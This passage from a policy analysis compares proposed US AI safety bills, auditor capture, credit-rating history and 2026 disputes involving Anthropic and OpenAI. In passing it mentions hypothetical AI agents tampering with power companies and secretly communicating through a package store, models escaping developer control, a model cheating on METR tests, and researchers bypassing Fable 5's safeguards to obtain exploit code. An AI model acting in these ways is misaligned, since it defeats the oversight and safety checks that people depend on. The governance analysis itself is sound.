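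The hypothetical agents are not for sale, however, and a requirement to approve releases may not cover a model that a company uses only on its own computers. The Hugging Face attack of 2026 also came from models in an internal test. The MONITOR Act would also let the government block dangerous models, so officials might still be able to stop the agents, but they would need to do more than withhold approval.

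### The same case under Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own bill to members of Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer regularly. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), they would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department would therefore learn of the agents by 5 April, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

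The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the agents, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The agents that tamper with power companies would probably meet this test. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has yet caused harm on this scale, but the judge would have to assess the risk of future harm.

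Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would stop the model before arguing its case, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would have to argue its case to a judge first, and the agents could keep running until the judge decided. A federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two in an ordinary case, so the decision need not take long if the evidence is simple. However, Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either the department or the evaluator.

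That standard matters most when test results are unclear. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. A Secretary acting under the FRONTIER Act could choose one scoring method and explain why, and a court would probably accept a reasonable explanation. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge with no technical staff would have to choose the method.

The draft also directs the judge to consider the harm that a stop would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that it does not mention the harm from letting the model run. His objection is only partly fair, because the judge must already have found a risk above the threshold of $1 billion or 50 people. But a $1 trillion risk would meet the same threshold as a $1 billion risk, and the instruction Calvin criticizes does not direct the judge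 to treat the larger risk as a stronger reason to act.

Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable precaution against a government that might punish a company for political reasons. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch". He is more critical of the evaluators' status, since they could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He also thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino has said that the language overriding state law was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

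The draft improves on the July FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. It may also cover more companies. Baker Botts says the framework Anthropic published in June would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. That framework would therefore cover a developer of such models that spends billions on AI research but has no AI revenue, while the FRONTIER Act's IVO requirement would not.

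### Who finds, who decides and who reviews

Hashim and colleagues do not give day-by-day deadlines for the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act. The table is based on the assumption that federal courts could review an agency's final decisions under both bills, as they generally can.

| Bill | Who finds the danger | Who decides to stop the model | Who reviews the decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A licensed IVO | Commerce Secretary | The Secretary at a hearing, then a federal court after a final order | 72 hours to refer; no deadline to act; up to 45 days before a final order; then 90 days, renewable |
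| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Probably a federal court | Emergency power almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | An IVO | Commerce Department, which must approve a release | Probably a federal court | The model stays off the market until approval |
| Anthropic's draft | A registered evaluator | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Probably a higher court | 72 hours to report; then as long as the judge takes |

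### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act made little visible progress in its first months. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a cosponsor, called in August for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September and wanted to add language on containing models. By early December Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's rewrite, although she was still talking to him. The SAFE AI Act was then the only one of the three congressional proposals with a Republican sponsor.

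Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. The next Congress will be more favourable to them. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The House's new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus already has more than two dozen members.

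Democrats have not agreed on who will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. The choice of committee could affect which bill survives, since the bills have different sponsors and differ on who should do the testing.

The president is a bigger obstacle. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that sceptical Republicans might help the Democrats, but reports that Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry. In February his administration told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill, which the senate then did not pass. That bill would mainly have required safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and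 would not have created an IVO system. A federal law that let officials suspend models would impose far more on developers, though Trump might object less to a power that his Commerce Secretary would hold.

Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House if every member voted. A compromise with the White House is therefore more likely than a law passed over its objections, and it could easily be closer to Anthropic's draft than to the SAFE AI Act.

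A law's timing could matter as much as its text. If Trump signed a law in July 2027 with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, most of its duties would begin in January 2029, the month his successor takes office, but Trump's Commerce Secretary would hold the emergency powers almost from the start.

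## How a checking body becomes a concentration of power, and what limits it

A body that checks powerful companies becomes a concentration of power when the companies it governs, and the public, cannot contest, replace or avoid it. Contesting it means getting someone else to review its decisions while the outcome still matters. Replacing it means dismissing its leaders, letting its charter expire or giving its work to another body. Avoiding it means doing without its approval or getting approval elsewhere.

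Developers have to obey an auditor with enforcement powers, so protection against abuse has to come from the ability to contest the auditor's decisions and to replace it. The public needs this protection too, but it is harder to arrange. A developer can usually challenge an agency's order in court, but someone who thinks the agency should have stopped a model usually can't sue to make it act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce. An agency could therefore be accountable to the few developers it regulates and to hardly anyone else.

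A checking body can become a concentration of power because too few people can do its job, the companies it checks win it over, politicians use it for their own ends, or it protects established companies from new ones.

### The credit-rating agencies

John Moody began selling ratings of railroad bonds to investors in 1909. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. For about sixty years investors paid for the ratings, so an agency that rated borrowers too generously risked losing its customers. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. The economist Lawrence White, in *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), suggests photocopiers as one possible reason, since investors could copy a ratings manual instead of buying it.

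In 1975 the SEC let stockbrokers hold less capital against bonds that a "nationally recognized" agency rated highly. It gave this status at once to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, without defining what another firm had to do to earn it. The SEC admitted four more firms over the next 25 years, but by the end of 2000 mergers had brought the number back to three. Regulators meanwhile wrote ratings into rules for money market funds, banks and insurers. The agencies could not forbid a bond sale, but a company that wanted to sell to these buyers needed a good rating from one of the three. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the agencies were by then selling regulatory licences more than information.

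A borrower could not easily avoid a credit rating agency or contest its opinion. In 1993 a school district in Jefferson County, Colorado, hired two of Moody's competitors to rate its bonds. Moody's published a negative comment anyway while the bonds were on sale, and the district had to offer buyers better terms. A federal appeals court rejected the district's lawsuit in 1999 because the First Amendment protected Moody's opinion.

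The rating agencies' worst failure came in the financial crisis of 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. In 2006 it gave that rating to about 30 securities every working day, and it eventually downgraded 83% of them. The banks that sold the securities paid the agencies to rate them, but that probably explains only part of the failure. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and an honest agency with the same model would have made many of the same mistakes.

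Congress then struggled to control the agencies. In July 2010 it exposed them to lawsuits over ratings quoted in the documents that companies give to buyers of new securities. The agencies responded by refusing to let anyone quote their ratings. SEC rules required a rating in the documents for many bonds backed by loans, so sales of those bonds began to stall. The SEC waived its rule almost immediately and later extended the waiver indefinitely. Congress also told regulators to remove ratings from their rules, but this did little to reduce the agencies' dominance. About ten firms now have the official status, but the original three account for about 95% of outstanding ratings.

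No law gave credit rating agencies enforcement powers, but they gradually gained similar influence as regulators wrote more rules that relied on their ratings. An AI auditor could gain power in the same way if insurers, state purchasing offices and federal contracting offices all began to ask for its certificate, even if the law that created the auditor described the certificate as voluntary.

### More auditors, rotation and market reviews

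Licensing several auditors is the obvious remedy for such a shortage. It lets a developer leave an unfair auditor and the government close a bad one, but it can also lower standards. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) studies the period in which Fitch grew into a serious rival to the two larger credit rating agencies. Where Fitch had a bigger share of the market, the other two gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well.

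A shortage of auditors also protects the incompetent ones. Scholl points out that the accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business. An authority with only two qualified AI auditors would have the same reason to be lenient with both.

In May 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to rate new securities, so that banks could not choose the most generous one. The final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning auditors can work, but it requires a pool of them to draw from.

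Rotation, which makes a developer change auditors every few years, keeps the two from becoming close over a long period. Its main drawback is lost knowledge. If a new team needs six months to understand a developer's systems, it spends a quarter of a two-year term learning, compared with a tenth of a five-year term. A yearly review of the audit market has much smaller drawbacks and can warn lawmakers that one auditor is becoming dominant. But a review doesn't provide training, so a government might also have to pay for it or lend its own testers to new audit firms.

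### What it costs to keep an auditor honest

The economist Jean Tirole modeled capture in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal, such as a legislature, hires a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence against the agent, which it can hide but can't forge. The agent will pay to have it hidden.

Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont later used a simpler version that applies easily to an AI auditor. Suppose a finding would cost a developer an amount D. The developer will pay up to D to suppress it, but a bribe loses some of its value because both sides must disguise the payment and may get caught. If each dollar paid is worth only k dollars to the auditor, the largest bribe is worth kD to it. The auditor therefore stays honest if its reward for reporting, w, is at least kD.

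If the developer has $1 billion at stake and k is 0.05, the reward for a single finding must be at least $50 million, about three times METR's $17 million grant from the Audacious Project. An auditor that would lose its licence and future fees for a false report also gains from honesty, so the reward need not be a bonus. But if a client pays the auditor $5 million a year, the auditor would have to count ten years of those fees, without discounting, to reach $50 million.

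The formula implies that a government can keep an auditor honest more cheaply by making bribes harder to deliver, which lowers k, or by making a bad finding less expensive for the developer, which lowers D. In the earlier cautious example, a month's delay cost $170 million, so the reward would need to be $8.5 million. A one-week delay would cost about $40 million, so the reward would need to be only $2 million. Short, limited orders therefore reduce both the incentive for corruption and the cost of mistakes.

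A future job can serve as a bribe without anyone breaking the law, and nobody needs to make an explicit offer if the auditor's staff know that developers hire people they like. If staff value each dollar of a possible future salary at 20 cents because the job may never come, k is 0.2 and the necessary reward rises to $200 million. Large offers would not look suspicious in this industry. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. If an auditor received a similar offer, an outsider could hardly tell whether it was for their skill or for keeping quiet.

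Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a future job makes examiners lenient. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who later joined companies they had rated gave those companies inflated ratings before they moved. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia et al., 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had mostly been tougher, perhaps to show off their skills, though there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. The difference may depend on who does the hiring, since a law firm wants someone who knows how to win cases, while a rated company may simply want a good rating. AI evaluators are closer to the credit analysts, because the companies they examine are also the most likely to hire them.

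Rewards for findings create a different danger if an auditor can exaggerate its evidence. A $50 million reward would give the auditor a strong reason to describe an ambiguous test result as alarming, or to threaten a developer with such a report unless it paid. Fahad Khalil, Jacques Lawarrée and Sungho Yun, in *Bribery versus Extortion* (2010), conclude that preventing extortion should come first. Extortion punishes someone who obeyed the rules, whereas a bribe at least costs a guilty party something. An independent retest protects the developer better than a large reward does, because the auditor can't easily control the retest's result.

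### Splitting supervision between two bodies

Laffont and Martimort, in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), found that dividing supervision between regulators can make capture harder. A single regulator that knows everything about a company can use that knowledge to bargain for favours. If each of two regulators knows only part, neither can promise the company that its secret will stay hidden.

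Suppose one auditor has found the $1 billion fault, and the developer thinks there is an even chance that a second auditor will report it too. Silencing the first auditor is then worth only $500 million to the developer. With k at 0.05, a reward of $25 million is enough to keep that auditor honest. The smaller reward works only if the auditors can't easily make a joint deal with the developer and the developer doesn't know what each auditor has found.

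Two bodies that keep their findings secret from each other may miss a problem. Suppose one reads network logs and notices unexplained messages between machines, while the other tests the model's behaviour and notices that it is good at finding shared files. Together they would suspect that agents were communicating through a package store, but separately they might dismiss both observations. Two bodies also make duplicate demands for records and may issue conflicting orders. After an accident they can blame each other, as critics said the East India Company and the Board of Control did.

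A reasonable compromise is for each body to submit its first findings separately to the authority before comparing them with the other's. The developer could not be sure of suppressing a finding, and the auditors would lose only a week or two. But the official who receives both reports could still suppress them, and that danger is harder to solve by adding auditors.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

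The 2026 dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic shows how an official with broad discretion over a company can use that discretion to punish criticism. The dispute began over a two-year contract, worth up to $200 million, that Anthropic won from the department in July 2025. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision.

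The facts here come mainly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

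On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on 27 August, finding that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied the company a hearing before acting, and exceeded its authority under the statute it relied on. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum produced after two of its three actions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't see. It had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling the company a threat, and it kept negotiating with Anthropic afterwards.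 Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier, and she rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims and its claims against some of the agencies.

But Hegseth had made another designation, which Anthropic (2026) challenged in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. This designation relied on a 2018 law with a broader definition of a supply chain risk, and on 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the statute in the California case requires a risk of sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 law covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports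 that the majority did not disagree with the California ruling.

The government therefore lost under one statute and won under another. The surviving designation still keeps Claude out of military systems and contractors' work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials might now use the 2018 law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

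The Defense Department was acting as a customer here, and customers can reasonably reject a supplier's terms. The case still matters for the design of an AI auditor, because a secretary who controls a safety power could use it in a similar dispute. The courts gave Anthropic some protection, but slowly. Lin issued a temporary injunction 27 days after the February announcement, and her final ruling took six months.

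### Why Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

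The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The model identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests.

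The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable became available again the next day. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the news of the controls ending came from the company. Anthropic also provided the explanation of the fault, which it had a strong interest in calling minor, and the government may have had secret information. But if the weaker models really could do the same things, the suspension prevented very little harm.

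The order used export controls, which normally stop sensitive goods and technology from reaching foreigners. The main export control law, from 2018, exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies. A developer in Anthropic's position could still bring a constitutional claim, but would struggle to get a judge to examine the technical evidence. Anthropic objected to the procedure, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress had written into law.

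### Requests that work like approvals

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Under its terms, nothing in the relevant section authorized a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Yet later that month his administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

On 26 June OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to GPT 5.6 and told the government who they were. Sam Altman told his staff that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 8 July Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the company could release the model broadly. A White House official denied that this was an approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that timing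 was entirely up to the companies.

The official may have been right about the law but still misleading about the situation. OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's new models off the market, so a request from the same government could hardly have felt optional, even if no one mentioned the competitor. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had started working with officials on the release before the Fable order, so fear of a similar order can't fully explain its cooperation.

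The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these steps together as licensing without a statute. The Center, a liberal think tank, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries more that a secret process could let an administration, for instance, give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election as a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic one. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

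Informal influence can also help a company. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly to take him back. Companies have reason to please an official who can do them favours as well as one who can hurt them.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that official "advice" can be unconstitutional censorship. A Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books had sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, and police officers had followed up with visits. A developer could make a similar argument against an auditor's request, but it would have to show that releasing a model is protected speech and that the request was really a threat. It would also have to sue the auditor whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

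### Reasons, deadlines, courts and Congress

Reformers propose several protections against political use, and the events of 2026 give some idea of what each can do.

A written finding commits officials to a reason that a court can later compare with their conduct. The government's late memorandum and contradictory threats considerably hurt its case in California. But writing reasons takes time, and a detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards could help an attacker. A law can address most of these problems by letting officials publish a redacted version and send the full one to the developer, a judge and Congress.

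Short expiry dates limit the damage from a bad order, because officials must make a new case to renew it. They also encourage a developer to wait for the order to expire instead of fixing a difficult fault. If repairs take three months and an order expires after one, the government has to prove its case three times to keep an unsafe model off the market.

Courts can decide independently, but an ordinary lawsuit may outlast the order it challenges. Lin's temporary injunction came quickly for a federal case, but it still took nine days longer than the entire Fable suspension. A judge would have to hear an emergency case within a few days to make much difference. Even then, judges can disagree, as the California and Washington courts did over similar conduct under different statutes.

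Notifying Congress of secret orders is a very small burden. It lets committee members ask about the orders and spot a pattern that a single company could not see. It is much less effective when the president's party controls both chambers and does not want to embarrass the president.

### Do audits protect established developers?

Opponents argue that compulsory audits raise the cost of entry and so protect companies that are already dominant. There is evidence for this in other fields. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied the EU's 2018 privacy law, which applied to both small and large technology suppliers. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer outside suppliers, the market was 17% more concentrated, and Google had gained market share.

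Size thresholds weaken the objection considerably. The smallest company that would need an IVO under the July text of the FRONTIER Act spends an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI development. If an IVO cost $10 million a year, it would add about 0.3% to that spending, and any company deterred by that increase would not have been close to competing at the frontier.

Companies may limit their size or spending to stay just below a threshold. In France, where many labour rules apply from 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with 49 (*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, 2016). An AI company might similarly keep its three-year spending just below the act's $10 billion threshold. More seriously, although the threshold protects new competitors, it could let a cheap but dangerous model escape an audit.

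The objection is stronger against bodies that decide who may enter the market. The Interstate Commerce Commission let existing trucking companies object to new ones. An AI licensing authority could keep out a competitor without openly favouring anyone, by writing standards around methods that only the largest developers use. Ordinary audits of companies that are already large carry much less of this risk.

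### How the FRONTIER Act's safeguards would hold up

The U.S. House of Representatives bill addresses all four dangers, but unevenly. To detect a shortage of auditors, it requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence and the barriers to entry. However, the time developers have to hire an IVO starts running once one licensed IVO has room for a client, so the system could begin with a single auditor.

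A new competitor might then have trouble complying. A developer that becomes very large after the system starts has 90 days to hire an IVO, and the bill makes no exception if every IVO is fully booked. The penalties could reach $365 million a year. The largest developers could make this worse by reserving the available auditors under long contracts. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a bad IVO's licence but doesn't specify what its clients should do if no other IVO remains. Letting developers wait for an available auditor, while government testers fill in, would fix both problems at little cost.

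To limit capture, the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding. The text itself does not ban IVO staff from later working for developers, or require auditor rotation. The Under Secretary can also order an assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which comes close to the second auditor in Laffont and Martimort's argument. How much protection this gives depends on how often the Under Secretary orders such assessments.

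The auditors' immunity from lawsuits weakens the limits on their power. Victims of a catastrophe can sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct, and they need clear and convincing evidence. They can't demand documents from the IVO until it has had a chance to seek dismissal. If an IVO knowingly hid a fault and the model then caused $5 billion of damage without injuring anyone, the victims couldn't recover any of their losses from the IVO. The bill forbids an IVO to lie in its reports but sets no fine for doing so. The IVO could still lose its licence, and prosecutors might charge it under the general law against false statements to the government.

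There is a good argument for some protection, because an audit firm with $20 million in revenue could not survive a $1 billion lawsuit, and without immunity few might apply for a licence. But Congress could limit damages without nearly abolishing them. Germany caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence at €16 million. A similar cap for AI auditors, with no cap for deliberate deception, would still leave them with money at risk.

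The bill's protections against political use are better. A final emergency order needs a written factual basis, and the Secretary must publish the order. Within three days, four congressional committees must receive a copy of every order, including provisional orders, which the Secretary does not have to publish.

Officials may restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure, but they could avoid this rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners or protecting the military's supply chain. The rule would not have covered the designations of Anthropic in February and March, and it might not have covered the Fable order, depending on how the government described its concern. An informal request might count as a forbidden restriction, but a company that has agreed to it is unlikely to sue.

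Emergency orders can also apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". If one customer is planning an attack, an order can cut off that customer while everyone else keeps using the model. But a dishonest Secretary could also use this power to decide who gets access. The Secretary would have to connect the choice to a catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't expressly forbid discrimination by political opinion, but it could do so with one added sentence.

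Delayed court review is the weakest part of the safeguards. No judge can examine the facts behind a provisional order, which may last 45 days, so an 18-day suspension like Fable's could begin and end without any review of the evidence. The bill still allows claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it is less clear about claims that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic, which was one of Anthropic's winning arguments in California. A judge might well hear such a claim anyway, because courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to bar constitutional claims. But the developer would first have to convince the judge that the court could hear it, and its model would be off the market in the meantime.

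### When the check is less dangerous than what it checks

The fifth premise of the balance-of-power argument is that an auditor's power would be less dangerous than the power it checks. Whether this is true depends on how the auditor is designed.

| Design | How to contest it | How to replace it | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor that only reports | Publish a reply | Hire another | Ignore the advice |
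| Only one auditor can issue a compulsory certificate | Appeal, if the law allows it | Very hard without a substitute | Impossible |
| Informal government requests | Sue without a formal order to challenge | Elect a new president | Refuse and risk retaliation |
| FRONTIER Act's provisional order | A hearing run by the Secretary who issued it | The president dismisses the Secretary | Impossible |
| Several auditors find facts, an agency orders, a judge reviews within days | An independent judge | Revoke a licence or dismiss officials | Change auditors, but not agencies |

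A mistaken or spiteful stop does limited damage if it is short. In the earlier example, a 45-day delay cost a developer about $0.25 billion on the cautious estimate and $6.2 billion if it lost all its revenue. Both sums are large, but small compared with the harm from a disaster that kills thousands of people. The FRONTIER Act's final orders are more worrying because the Secretary can keep renewing them with only limited court review. Requiring a judge's approval to continue an order past the first 90 days would limit the damage from abuse.

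If a developer captures an auditor and the auditor merely fails to act, the public is roughly as exposed as it would be without one, provided the other checks still work. The July text would weaken some of those checks by barring states from requiring their own audits or incident reports. If the Secretary then ignored an IVO's warning, state officials would have fewer ways to learn of the danger. Trahan's November version removes much of this problem by letting states keep stricter laws, so that the new check adds to the old ones.

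The most serious danger is a government that uses its power over models to strengthen its hold on the country. Davidson and colleagues' coup scenarios include some led by heads of state, and a head of state planning a coup would gain a great deal from deciding who may use the best models. This is a reason to give the authority only what Montesquieu called the power of rejecting. The authority could require a developer to keep a model offline until the developer's test machines were properly isolated, but it could not dictate how the model answers political questions or which party's campaign may use it.

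The fifth premise is therefore fairly convincing for a body that can only block or pause a model, must give reasons, relies on several auditors it doesn't control, and issues orders that expire after a few weeks unless a judge extends them. It is doubtful for the FRONTIER Act's July text, mainly because that text delays court review and allows unlimited renewals, though a few amendments could change that. It fails for a sole auditor with an indefinite veto, and for a system of secret requests. The safer body would also be weaker, because it would sometimes lose in court or run out of time before a developer had repaired a dangerous model. Its supporters would have to accept that risk.
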